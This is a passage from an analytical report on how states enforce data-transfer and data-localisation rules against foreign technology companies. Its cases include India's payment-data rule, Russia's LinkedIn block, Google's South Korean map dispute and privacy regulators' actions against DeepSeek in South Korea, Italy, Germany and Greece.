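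TikTok changed how it handled European data while the inquiry was under way, announcing Project Clover in 2023 and putting its cost at €12 billion. Pressure from European regulators was probably only part of the reason, since American politicians were threatening to ban the app and several governments had barred it from officials' phones. The American government had made concessions to help companies such as Meta, but China did not change its surveillance laws to help TikTok.

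Fines have added little immediate pressure. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines across all companies by September 2026 but had received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before the company owes it, and an appeal can take years.

### Could one smaller state have done the same?

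In the Meta and TikTok cases, Ireland's DPC was acting as lead authority for the whole European market, because both companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The cases therefore don't prove that the regulator of a country with fewer than 5.5 million people can confront a very large company alone. The DPC had not wanted to fine Meta, but other national authorities objected to its draft, and the EDPB instructed it to impose the fine. Meta's finance chief had put EU users' share of the company's worldwide advertising sales at about 10%, and an order covering only Irish users would have threatened a tiny share of Meta's revenue.

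A national authority in the EU can act alone against a foreign company's local customers. In a decision published in January 2022, Austria's data protection authority found that an Austrian website had broken the transfer rules by using Google Analytics, a tool for measuring visitors. It rejected the transfer complaint against Google itself because those rules bind the exporter, in this case the website. French and Italian regulators reached similar conclusions about websites in their countries, and Google introduced a version that did not store visitors' IP addresses. Austria's ruling mattered to Google partly because it applied a law shared with 29 other countries.

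Outside the EU, several smaller states can make adequacy findings of their own. They have mostly followed the EU's lead.

| State | Its power | How it has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | The government lists adequate countries | The Swiss data protection commissioner withdrew support for the American arrangement in September 2020, after *Schrems II*. The government approved a replacement from September 2024 |
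| Israel | Regulations of 2001 permit transfers to countries that may receive data from the EU on the same terms | The regulator withdrew reliance on Safe Harbor in 2015 and on Privacy Shield in 2020, after the EU rulings |
| South Korea | Since 2023 the privacy regulator can recognise equivalent countries | It recognised the EU first, in September 2025 |
| Brazil | The data protection authority can recognise adequate countries | It recognised the EU in January 2026, as part of a mutual arrangement |

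None of these findings appears to have changed a large state's law. Switzerland came closest to winning something from the United States. In June 2024 the US Attorney General designated it a "qualifying state", which lets its residents use the redress mechanism. But the United States had already created that mechanism because of the EU, and it set its own conditions for designation. Under Biden's order, a qualifying state's surveillance must include appropriate safeguards for Americans' data, the state must permit commercial data transfers, and its designation must serve American national interests.

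Kenyans and Brazilians benefit from the order's general limits on surveillance, which apply regardless of nationality. They cannot use the complaint mechanism unless the Attorney General designates their countries. A smaller state may therefore gain from the EU's bargaining without any adequacy power of its own, but the United States can withhold access to the complaint mechanism.

Parts of the TikTok ruling would help a smaller regulator if its own courts took the same view. If the company has to prove that data are safe, the regulator does not have to hire specialists in foreign surveillance law. The regulator still needs enough staff to answer every argument the company makes, and its order has to survive appeal. A country outside the EU also has only its own market to give the company a reason to comply.

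### How EU adequacy limits a country's own transfer rules

A country that wants an EU adequacy decision has to control where European data are sent from its territory. Otherwise a company could send the data to Japan or New Zealand and from there to a country with weak protection. The GDPR therefore requires the Commission to examine a country's rules on onward transfers.

New Zealand amended its privacy law in 2010 so that its privacy commissioner could block European data from passing through the country to places with inadequate protection. Japan accepted special rules for European data before the European Commission granted it an adequacy decision in 2019. Japanese law lets companies send data abroad to firms certified under an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation privacy scheme, which the United States has promoted, but the special rules exclude that option for European data. Israel adopted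 additional duties for European data in 2023, including on deletion and accuracy, and later extended them to other data held in the same databases.

South Korea made a larger change, turning its privacy regulator into a central authority with enforcement powers in 2020 after negotiations stalled over the regulator's limited powers and independence. The Commission approved data transfers to South Korea the following year. The EU has thus obtained legal changes from several smaller states, but none of those states has obtained such changes from a large one.

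The Commission could withdraw a country's adequacy decision if its government gives American or Chinese AI companies a looser transfer regime. Keeping the stricter rules can conflict with trade deals that oblige the government to allow transfers. The threat of withdrawal can also help in negotiations, because officials can tell Washington that their exporters would lose free access to European data if they made a concession.

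The constraint varies by country. Canada's federal privacy law lets companies send data abroad without prior approval if they remain responsible for protecting the data, and the European Commission confirmed Canada's adequacy in January 2024. In 2025 Britain loosened its test for approving other countries from essential equivalence to protection that is "not materially lower", and the Commission still renewed Britain's adequacy that December.

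EU approval does not require a country to keep data at home, and the Commission has argued against such rules. India's 2018 draft privacy bill would have required companies to keep copies of personal data in the country, and Commission officials objected that this was unnecessary and could do harm.

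## What happened when countries required foreign companies to keep data at home?

A few months before India's draft privacy bill of 2018 appeared, the country's central bank imposed a stricter rule on one industry, ordering every company running a payment system in India to store its payment data only there. American card networks fought the order but eventually obeyed it. Few other governments were as successful. In the decade before chatbots became popular, Russia blocked one social network and fined several others, while Indonesia and Brazil dropped most of their demands. South Korea withheld its detailed maps from Google for 19 years before agreeing in 2026 to release them with conditions.

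### India and the card networks

The Reserve Bank of India's one-page circular *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) gave companies six months to store the full details of every transaction "only in India", and until the end of 2018 to submit an audit report. Companies could also store data on the foreign part of an international payment abroad. The bank wanted its supervisors to have unrestricted access to the data.

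American Express, Mastercard and Visa lobbied together against the order. According to a Reuters report in The Wire, they said it would cost them millions of dollars and weaken their fraud detection, and they feared that other governments would copy it. In the terms used earlier, they were worried about S as well as C. In May 2018 the bank told them to comply. Two Indian competitors, the card network RuPay and the payments company Paytm, already stored their data in India. NDTV later reported that the American companies had persuaded officials to consider softening the rule, over Paytm's objections.

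Visa and Mastercard say they met the October deadline. Mastercard began storing Indian data at its centre in Pune on 6 October 2018, and Visa was storing its data locally by 15 October, according to BloombergQuint's *Data Localisation Will Make Digital Payments Expensive, Inefficient*. Ajay Banga, then Mastercard's chief executive, described the task as putting "a bunch of servers on the ground". In 2019 Mastercard began deleting Indian data from its servers abroad and announced a processing centre in India costing about $350 million, according to Inc42's *Mastercard Begins To Delete Indian Users Data From Global Servers*.

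The central bank made one concession in June 2019. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2019), a set of answers to companies' questions, allowed them to process payments abroad if they deleted the data there within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. The bank thus required storage in India but not processing there, much as AI companies now distinguish data residency from inference residency.

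In 2021 the Reserve Bank of India decided that American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard were still breaking its data storage rule. It barred the first two from signing up new domestic customers from 1 May, and Mastercard from 22 July, according to India's Ministry of Finance in *Failure of Credit Card Companies to Comply RBI's Directive* (2021). The bank could do this because card networks need its authorisation to operate.

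When the Reserve Bank of India (2021) announced the Mastercard order, it said the order would not affect existing customers. This limited the harm to Indian cardholders, which made the threat easier to carry out. Indian banks could also switch to another network. RBL Bank, which had issued its credit cards on Mastercard's network, signed an agreement with Visa on the day of the announcement. Visa, a foreign competitor that had already complied, was therefore as useful to the regulator as a domestic one would have been.

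The Reserve Bank of India lifted its ban on Diners Club in November 2021, on Mastercard in June 2022 and on American Express in August 2022. American Express had 1.5 million active credit cards in India when the bank announced its ban and 1.36 million in June 2022, according to BQ Prime's *RBI Lifts Business Restrictions Placed On American Express*.

The bank never explained publicly what Mastercard had failed to do. The company may have had to rebuild part of its system, or only to produce an audit that satisfied the bank. The bank had decided not to rely on a company's own assurance that it stored data locally, and its sanction worked.

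### Russia, LinkedIn and the fines

Since September 2015, Russian law has required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data on servers in Russia. Unlike the Indian rule, it covers nearly every kind of business, most of which need no licence from the regulator, Roskomnadzor. It originally allowed companies to send copies abroad.

Russia's IT regulator, Roskomnadzor, took LinkedIn to court in 2016. This was the first such case against a foreign company with no office in Russia, according to *Russian Appellate Court Upholds LinkedIn Block in Russia* (Kulikova and Zhevid, 2016). LinkedIn lost in August and again on appeal in November. A week later, Roskomnadzor ordered telecoms operators to block the site (bne IntelliNews, *Russian IT watchdog blocks LinkedIn*, 2016). LinkedIn had asked to meet the regulator, but it did not move the data to Russia, and the site stayed blocked for years.

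Russia had little leverage over LinkedIn, which had just over six million Russian members out of 467 million worldwide, a little over 1%. Microsoft, which was buying LinkedIn at the time, had more to lose because it had a Russian subsidiary and sold software to Russian businesses. It had passed a Roskomnadzor inspection the same year, according to IAPP's *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia*.

Facebook and Twitter stayed in Russia without moving their user data there. In 2019, courts fined each company 3,000 roubles (less than $50). Legislators then raised the maximum fine to 6 million roubles, or 18 million for repeat offences. In August 2021, a Moscow court fined Facebook 15 million roubles (about $202,000) and Twitter 17 million (about $228,000), according to The Record's *WhatsApp, Facebook, and Twitter fined for not storing user data inside Russia*. Facebook's fine equalled roughly one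 minute of its revenue that year, which was about $118 billion.

Accounts differ on whether Facebook and Twitter had paid the fines they received in 2020. Global Voices' *Russian court issues bigger fines to social media companies* (2021) says neither had. The Record cites a statement from Roskomnadzor, the Russian regulator, that Facebook had paid and Twitter had not. Roskomnadzor's account is more likely to be right, because the regulator had no obvious reason to give Facebook undeserved credit.

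Facebook probably had reasons other than money for not complying. In March 2019 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would not store sensitive data in countries with a weak record on human rights. Servers in Russia would have put users' messages within reach of the Russian security services. For Facebook, C therefore included harm to its users and its reputation, which a larger fine would not have reduced.

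In March 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter over their treatment of state media and posts about the war. This ended the dispute over data storage without resolving it. That summer, courts fined other companies, including Tinder's owner (2 million roubles) and Snap (1 million roubles), according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian court fines WhatsApp, Snapchat, Tinder, Spotify, and Hotels.com* (2022).

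### Indonesia and Brazil

Indonesia's Government Regulation 82 of 2012 required operators of electronic systems for "public services" to put a data centre and a backup centre in the country within five years. The government never clearly defined a public service, and officials sometimes read the term broadly enough to include private websites and apps. Foreign technology companies and American trade officials opposed the rule, and the 2017 deadline passed without the government punishing any major foreign platform.

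In October 2019 Indonesia replaced its data localization rule with Regulation 71. Private companies may now store and process data abroad if they give Indonesian authorities access for supervision and law enforcement. Public bodies must still keep their data in Indonesia unless the technology they need is unavailable there, and financial regulators kept stricter rules for the companies they supervise.

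The old rule may still have had some effect. Google and Amazon both announced plans for groups of cloud data centres in Jakarta before the change, and opened them in 2020 and 2021 respectively. But Indonesia's fast-growing internet economy would have been reason enough to build there.

Indonesia had more success requiring foreign companies to register than requiring them to keep data in the country. Under a 2020 regulation, private operators had to register with the communications ministry, and in July 2022 the ministry blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games shop Steam for not doing so. Google and Meta had registered shortly before the deadline. Registration cost the companies much less than a data centre, but it also made it easier for officials to demand data from them.

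Brazil dropped its data storage proposal before it became law. In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had spied on President Dilma Rousseff's communications. Her government then added a clause to the Marco Civil da Internet, a pending bill on internet rights, that would have let the president require large internet companies, by decree, to store Brazilians' data in Brazil. Google and Facebook objected, and so did some members of Rousseff's own coalition, who were also fighting the bill's rules on equal treatment of internet traffic.

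Brazil's government dropped the local data storage clause from its internet bill in March 2014 to get the bill through the lower house, and President Dilma Rousseff signed the law in April. The final text instead applies Brazilian law to data that companies collect in Brazil, including foreign companies that serve Brazilians. This gave Brazil a legal claim over those companies without requiring them to store data there.

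### Rwanda and MTN

In Rwanda's best-known case, the telecoms regulator fined the local subsidiary of MTN, a South African telephone group, about 7 billion francs (then roughly $8.5 million) in May 2017. MTN ran the subsidiary's IT systems from a shared centre in Uganda. The regulator said this broke the terms of the subsidiary's licence and the regulator's orders to keep the systems in Rwanda.

Rwanda's fine on MTN was about 40 times Facebook's 2021 fine in Russia, although Rwanda has fewer than a tenth of Russia's people. MTN could not easily ignore it, because a mobile operator needs a licence, radio frequencies and masts in the country. The fine is better documented than what MTN moved back to Rwanda afterwards, so the case is stronger evidence that a small country can punish a licensed company than that it can make the company move its systems.

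In 2021, Rwanda went further with a privacy law that requires organisations to store personal data in the country unless the supervisory authority permits storage abroad. The law also covers companies that have no licence for a regulator to revoke, so the MTN case is a poor guide to how it will work.

### South Korea and Google's maps

South Korea's dispute with Google was over map data. According to Digital Today, anyone who wants to export a map more detailed than 1:25,000 needs the transport minister's approval. Google wanted to export the government's 1:5,000 map because it ran its map service from data centres abroad. The government refused in 2007 and again in 2016, saying that the data could expose military sites to North Korea. Without the map, Google could not offer driving or walking directions in the country.

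In 2016, the government had offered to approve the export if Google blurred sensitive sites on its satellite images, but Google refused, according to the University of Washington. Officials also wanted Google to run a data centre in South Korea, which would have made the export unnecessary. Google may have avoided building one for tax reasons. Korean competitors complained that it paid little corporate tax because it had no permanent base there.

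Google applied a third time in February 2025, and the government postponed its decision three times that year. This time Google agreed to blur the images. In September it also agreed to hide the coordinates of places in South Korea from users everywhere, as The Standard's *South Korea delays decision on Google's request to export map data* reported.

South Korea's government approved Google's export of map data on 27 February 2026 and dropped its demand for a Google data centre. Moon's *Korea clears exporting map data for Google, ends 19-year dispute* (2026) reports that a Korean partner must process the raw data on servers in South Korea, and that Google may export only base maps and transport networks that officials have reviewed. Google must also station a map officer in the country and have a "red button" procedure for security emergencies. It may use the data only for navigation and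 directions (The Korea Times, *Korea conditionally approves Google request to export map data*, 2026). Moon attributes the timing to American tariff pressure, not to any change in the security argument.

On 13 November 2026 the South Korean government confirmed that Google had met the main security conditions. Google had removed South Korean coordinates from its maps worldwide and built a system that blocks an app update if it detects restricted coordinates (Jie, *Google clears key map security checks in Korea*, 2026). The better maps could reach users in 2027. Officials can still suspend or revoke the permit after a serious breach (The Straits Times, *South Korea says Google has removed Korean coordinates from maps*, 2026), so they have kept some leverage.

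### What the successes have in common

| Case | Outcome | Permission the state could withhold | Staff or assets in the country | Domestic substitute | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, card networks, 2018–22 | Complied | Payment system authorisation | Yes | Partly (RuPay) | 1.4 billion |
| Russia, Microsoft, 2016 | Complied, according to the regulator | None for most services | Yes | Few | 144 million |
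| Russia, LinkedIn, 2016 | Left (blocked) | None | No | Partly (job sites) | 144 million |
| Russia, Facebook and Twitter, 2019–22 | Stayed despite fines | None | No local company | Yes (VKontakte) | 144 million |
| Indonesia, internet companies, 2012–19 | State relaxed the rule | None for most | Varied | Partly | 270 million |
| Brazil, internet companies, 2013–14 | State dropped the proposal | None | Yes, for the largest | Few | 200 million |
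| Rwanda, MTN, 2017 | Stayed and was fined | Telecoms licence | Yes | Yes (other operators) | 12 million |
| South Korea, Google Maps, 2007–26 | Google met security conditions; state dropped the data centre | Export permit | Office, but no data centre | Yes (Naver, TMAP, Kakao) | 52 million |

Well-known cases are not a random sample, because reporters and lawyers write about a localisation rule when a famous company resists it or a government blocks something. They rarely notice when a company rents a local server or a ministry never enforces its rule. In 2021 the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor said that 600 foreign companies had complied with Russia's law, according to TechNadu's *The Russian Internet Watchdog Returns With New Round of Fines*. That is far more companies than ever appeared in the news.

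That figure may be too high. Roskomnadzor listed Apple among the companies that had complied, then charged it the next year with failing to store data in Russia, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Airbnb, Apple, Google, Pinterest, Twitch face fines in Russia* (2022). It also said in 2016 that Google had taken the necessary steps, yet a court fined Google in 2021. Eight cases chosen this way can suggest why companies give in, but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

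The clearest pattern, seen in India and South Korea, is that companies changed their systems when they needed to get or recover an official's approval. A regulator that can withhold approval doesn't have to find the company, sue it and enforce the judgment, because the company loses business until it acts. In the earlier formula, this puts the chance that a company loses the market by refusing close to one.

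India's payments rule survived, while the general localisation requirement in its draft privacy bill never became law. Both concerned the same market, but the central bank could issue its rule by circular and the bill had to pass through parliament. The central bank's ability to act alone may have mattered as much as its power over payment companies' authorisations. Consumer chatbots usually need no comparable licence.

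Local staff and assets help governments collect fines, but seem to do less to change where a company keeps its data. Google, which had a Russian subsidiary, paid its 2021 fine on time and was charged again the next year for the same failure to store data locally. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in 2022 after Russian authorities seized its bank account in other disputes, so the authorities had much less left to threaten. In Brazil, police arrested Facebook's vice-president for Latin America in March 2016 because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not handed over messages in a criminal case. WhatsApp said it did not have the messages, and a judge ordered the executive's release the next day.

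A domestic substitute mainly lets a state keep refusing a foreign company. In October 2026 the Korean service Naver Map had 31.2 million monthly users in South Korea and Google Maps had 10.5 million, according to The Korea Times' *Google complies with Korea's security requirements for high-precision map data* (2026). Koreans could manage without Google Maps, so the government lost little by refusing Google for 19 years. But having a substitute did not get Google to build a data centre. Russians also had their own social networks, and blocking LinkedIn did not bring its data to Russia.

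A large market also did not guarantee success. Brazil and Indonesia each had well over 100 million people and backed down, and Facebook and LinkedIn did not comply with Russia's requirement even though the country had 144 million people. Rwanda was the only small market among these cases, so they do not show how small a country can be before companies stop taking its demands seriously.

The burden of complying mattered more. The card networks needed some local servers, and gained access to a country where people already held about 900 million cards. Google would not build a data centre in South Korea, but it accepted a partner's servers there. Complying would have exposed Facebook's users to the Russian state, and Russia offered the company nothing in return.

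### What the companies gave up

Most companies that complied changed where they stored data but did not change their products. An Indian customer's Mastercard worked the same way after the data moved to Pune, and Mastercard could still process payments abroad. The main gain for India's central bank was easier supervision, because it no longer had to rely on a foreign company to send it records. Companies that complied in Russia could still keep copies abroad, so the main gain there was probably easier access for the Russian authorities.

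Google Maps is the one clear case of a company changing its product. Google agreed to blur satellite images, remove Street View pictures of military sites and hide coordinates. It also has to leave contour lines out of the exported data. South Korea got these changes by setting conditions on what the maps show, and a rule about server location would not have produced them. It could set those conditions because it owned a detailed, publicly funded map that Google wanted. In exchange, Google will be able to offer directions there. Some of the changes also apply outside South Korea. Someone in Canada who looks up a street in Seoul on Google Maps no longer sees its latitude and longitude.

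## What did regulators in different countries get from DeepSeek?

DeepSeek faced privacy regulators in South Korea and 13 European countries within a few weeks in early 2025. The company, based in Hangzhou, China, was two years old and had fewer than 200 employees. In January it released R1, a model that it said matched one of OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost. Its free chatbot, which sent users' messages to servers in China, reached the top of Apple's American app store within days.

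The DeepSeek cases are easier to compare than the disputes over payment cards and maps because the company, product and timing were almost the same everywhere. The regulators' demands differed, as did the value of their markets to DeepSeek.

### South Korea

When DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025, its privacy policy existed only in Chinese and English. The policy omitted several things that Korean law requires, including how the company would destroy data and whom users could contact about privacy. It also allowed DeepSeek to record users' typing patterns, which the company later said it had never done.

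South Korea's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January. DeepSeek named a local representative and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law. According to Fortune (2025), the PIPC then recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while it made improvements, and the company accepted. The app left the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's app stores on the evening of 15 February, but people who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website still worked.

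Nam Seok, who led the PIPC's investigation, said that DeepSeek had recognised its own shortcomings and stopped new downloads voluntarily, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. The PIPC did not describe this as a ban, and DeepSeek could decide for itself when to resume downloads.

The PIPC announced its findings on 24 April. Until the suspension, DeepSeek sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without telling users or asking them, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*. The PIPC estimated that this affected about 1.5 million people. That estimate may count the same people many times, because it equals the app's roughly 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days.

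The most sensitive data were the prompts that DeepSeek passed to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it sent them for security and to improve the app, but the PIPC found that neither purpose required whole prompts.

DeepSeek had made most of its changes before the findings came out. On 17 March it began letting users opt out of having their prompts used for training, on 28 March it submitted a Korean privacy policy, and on 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). It also added an age check and fixed several security faults.

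The PIPC then made two sets of recommendations. For clear breaches of the law, it told DeepSeek to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine and publish its privacy policy in Korean. If DeepSeek accepted these within ten days, they would have the force of an order, and the company would have to report its progress within 60 days. Where the law was less clear, the PIPC suggested further improvements, such as finding and deleting any data about children under 14.

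Downloads resumed on 28 April, ten weeks after they stopped. DeepSeek's new Korean terms named the four foreign recipients and allowed users to refuse the transfers, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The same report described DeepSeek's acceptance of the recommendations as partial. A PIPC official said the regulator had not yet verified that the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine had been deleted, because it was still waiting for relevant documents.

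The PIPC had not asked DeepSeek to store data in South Korea, and Nam pointed out that ChatGPT sends data abroad too. The PIPC faulted DeepSeek for sending data abroad without telling users or getting their permission. South Korea won disclosure, some choice for users and an end to one flow of data, but DeepSeek still stored its users' chats in China.

### What South Korea checked afterwards

Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists a PIPC finding of 27 November 2025 that covers DeepSeek's suspension and corrective steps, and marks the case as concluded. The PIPC issued the finding during the final round of a competition for the best example of proactive public administration, so it had a reason to present the case as a success. The finding is therefore weaker evidence that Volcano Engine no longer holds the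 prompts than a published inspection report would be.

The PIPC said in December 2025 that companies had carried out, or submitted plans for, 103 of the 108 corrective measures due in the first half of that year. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) names several of the companies, but not DeepSeek. The total also combines completed measures with plans, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek deleted the prompts.

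In 2026 the PIPC followed up on some companies whose privacy policies it had rated as inadequate in 2025. It found that DeepSeek had answered Korean users' privacy questions in Chinese, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). On 9 September the PIPC recommended that DeepSeek and four other companies improve how they handle such requests. Tesla's Korean company had replied in English, and a Korean AI company called Wrtn had not replied at all. The PIPC also found fault with how the local agents of OpenAI and Nike dealt with complaints.

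Sixteen months after returning to the Korean app stores, DeepSeek was still failing at a task that needed little more than a translator. The PIPC found the failure because it had kept checking, and it responded with another recommendation.

### Italy

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where it got them, whether it stored them in China and whether it had trained its models on data scraped from the web. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

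The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and that registered users could still use the service. On 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The ban was still in force in January 2026, when Christakis and Raj published their comparison of the regulators' actions.

Before the ban, DeepSeek had removed its app from Italian app stores, which was less than the Garante wanted. Two weeks after the ban, it added a section on Europe to its privacy policy that set out users' rights and stated that its servers were in China. This made storage in China easier to see but did not stop it. Several other European authorities were also questioning DeepSeek by then, so Italy was only partly responsible for the change.

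The Garante had done much better with OpenAI. In March 2023 it banned ChatGPT, and OpenAI responded with clearer privacy notices and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. The Garante lifted the ban within weeks. The authority, the law and the basic threat were the same in both cases, but OpenAI wanted to serve Italians, whereas DeepSeek had told the Garante that it had no plans for Italy.

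### Germany and the app stores

Several German data protection authorities began a joint investigation in February 2025. DeepSeek did not comply with the Berlin authority's May 2025 request about its data transfers to China.

BlnBDI then reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google on 27 June under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Article 16 lets people report illegal content to a platform, which must review the report and decide what to do. BlnBDI coordinated with the authorities of three other German states and informed the federal agency that enforces the Act. Both companies declined to remove the app, which was still in their German stores in January 2026.

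An order to DeepSeek would have been hard to enforce because the company had no establishment in the EU. Apple and Google have Irish companies that run their European stores, so a regulator can reach them easily. But the Berlin authority had sent them a report, not an order, and it rested on the disputed claim that DeepSeek's transfers were unlawful. Apple and Google would have had to decide for themselves whether that was true.

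Christakis and Raj see promise in this route, but worry that it leaves private companies to judge complex privacy disputes, and that stores could remove an app in one EU country while keeping it in another.

Neither Apple nor Google removed the app against DeepSeek's wishes in any of the three countries. DeepSeek agreed to its removal in South Korea and withdrew it in Italy, and the app stayed in the stores in Germany. Removal also has a limited effect, since it leaves the website and the copies already on people's phones. In some regions, Chinese phones such as Huawei's come with DeepSeek preloaded or built in, so a decision by Apple or Google makes no difference to the owners of those phones.

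A government that wants an app removed from the app stores therefore needs the legal power to order it. Even then, it would depend on two American companies to carry out a decision about a Chinese one. They might comply for a country where they earn a lot, but a very small country has less leverage over them.

### Greece, Iceland and other small states

Greece won a clearer result than Germany by asking for much less. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, asked the country's data protection authority to investigate DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, and the authority opened an investigation a week later. On 21 May it issued an interim ruling ordering DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, as the GDPR requires. DeepSeek named Prighter, a firm in Vienna, on 28 May, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day.

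German authorities had been asking about the missing representative since February, and Luxembourg's had complained about it publicly. Greece's ruling is still the most likely reason DeepSeek appointed one, because the company acted within a week of it after months of inaction. Since one representative serves the whole EU, an order from a country of about 10 million people probably gave regulators in every member state an address to write to.

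DeepSeek's appointment of a representative gave regulators someone to contact, but it did not make the company do what they asked. A month later, Berlin's regulator still had not got what it wanted from DeepSeek, so it sent its notices to Apple and Google.

Iceland, with about 400,000 people, also applies the GDPR. In July 2025 its government website, Ísland.is, published the notice *Google and Apple informed that the Smart Application DeepSeek does not meet* (2025), which explained the German action and why the data transfers were considered illegal. According to the notice, Apple and Google had to decide whether to block the app in Germany. It did not announce an Icelandic order or ask the stores to act in Iceland.

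Other authorities also warned their residents instead of trying to change DeepSeek. Luxembourg's told people never to enter personal or confidential data, and Lithuania's advised them to avoid the app or use it with extreme caution. The Dutch authority warned users against uploading other people's details, which might end up in China without those people knowing. A warning takes few resources and no cooperation from the company, so it suits a very small regulator. But it leaves the company free to carry on as before, and protects only people who hear it and have an alternative.

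In India, two lawyers asked the Delhi High Court in February 2025 to ban DeepSeek. In October the court asked the government how it planned to deal with the service's security and privacy risks. The court was waiting for a detailed plan when Christakis and Raj wrote.

| Country | What the authority sought | What DeepSeek did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Lawful transfers, deletion of prompts sent to Volcano Engine, Korean terms | Made most changes within ten weeks | Storage in China; no confirmation in April 2025 that the prompts were gone; replies in Chinese in 2026 |
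| Italy | Information, then an end to processing Italians' data | Withdrew the app and denied that EU law applied | Ban still in force in January 2026 |
| Germany (Berlin) | An end to transfers to China, proof of safeguards or removal of the app | Did not comply | App still in both stores in January 2026 |
| Greece | An EU representative | Appointed one within a week | Storage in China |
| Iceland | Nothing of its own; it publicised the German action | Nothing specific to Iceland | Storage in China |

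No European authority persuaded DeepSeek to store Europeans' data outside China. Christakis notes that the company has not offered local storage, assessed the risks of the transfers it may be making, or explained what access Chinese authorities might have to the data.

### How far DeepSeek spread

Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators slowed DeepSeek in the West but not elsewhere. They cite a US government evaluation that found worldwide downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by 960% in the nine months after R1 came out, a period that included the Italian ban, the Korean suspension and the German notices.

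The 960% figure measures downloads of model weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, not use of the chatbot. A company in Milan that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines sends nothing to DeepSeek in China, so the Garante's ban on DeepSeek's processing does not apply to it. The rise shows that demand for the models continued after the regulators acted, but it is little evidence of whether their actions reduced use of the app.

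Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share, which Christakis and Raj also use, are closer to the point. The share was low in North America and Europe and much higher in several other countries:

| Country | Estimated DeepSeek share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |
| Ethiopia | 18% |
| Zimbabwe | 17% |

Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in describing Chinese AI as a growing force, so the exact percentages call for some caution. The pattern is still plausible, because American AI services are restricted or unavailable in Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria, and a free chatbot appeals to people who cannot afford a subscription.

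It is harder to show that privacy regulators kept DeepSeek's share low in Europe. Europeans could easily use ChatGPT and other American services instead. Many governments had also barred DeepSeek from officials' devices, and some large employers had banned it at work. Christakis and Raj do not compare Italy with a similar country that had no ban, so the effect of the Garante's ban is unknown.

These figures still help explain why European threats had little force. In the earlier formula, P is the profit a provider would lose by leaving. For DeepSeek in Italy, P was small in 2025 because the chatbot was free, though it might have been larger later if the company had planned to sell subscriptions there. DeepSeek could also gain users in Africa and Russia without satisfying a European regulator.

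### Why South Korea got more than Europe

Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for DeepSeek's greater cooperation in South Korea: the PIPC's record of tough enforcement, Korean rules on local representatives, and the value of the Korean market.

The PIPC had a strong enforcement record, but the Garante's was at least as striking. In July 2024 the PIPC fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won (about $1.4 million) for passing shoppers' details to foreign sellers without telling them, as IAPP reports. It had also ordered an AI model destroyed in a case involving Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service. The Garante had banned ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, the month before R1 came out. A company that feared regulators because of their past decisions should have taken Italy seriously too.

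The rules on local representatives explain even less. South Korea strengthened them in April 2025, after DeepSeek had already named a representative and changed its product. Also, the strengthened rule applies to foreign companies with a business unit in the country, and DeepSeek does not seem to have had such a unit. The PIPC's complaints in 2026 about the agents of OpenAI and Nike suggest that having a local agent does not guarantee good service.

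South Korea has since extended the idea to AI law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic agent, including those with at least a million daily Korean users, according to *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (정 and 이, 2026). That threshold is 20 times DeepSeek's early audience, though the requirement can also apply to a company because of its revenue. The penalty for not appointing an agent is 20 million won, roughly $14,000.

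There is better evidence for the commercial explanation. In March 2025 the PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said DeepSeek had told the regulator that it considered the Korean market important and would try to comply, according to Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee* (2025). That may have been flattery, but DeepSeek had told the Garante the opposite two months earlier. Still, the size of the Korean market can't be the whole reason, because the free app had only 50,000 daily users there, and satisfying the GDPR would have opened a much richer market of about 450 million people.

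The cost of meeting each demand explains more. South Korea's PIPC wanted consent or another legal basis for transfers, a translated policy and the deletion of some prompts. DeepSeek could do all of this without moving its servers. Berlin wanted it to stop sending data to China or prove that the data were as well protected there as in the EU. A contract cannot bind the Chinese government, so DeepSeek would probably have had to run a separate service outside China for Europeans. C was therefore far higher for Berlin's demand than for the PIPC's, whatever DeepSeek thought of each market.

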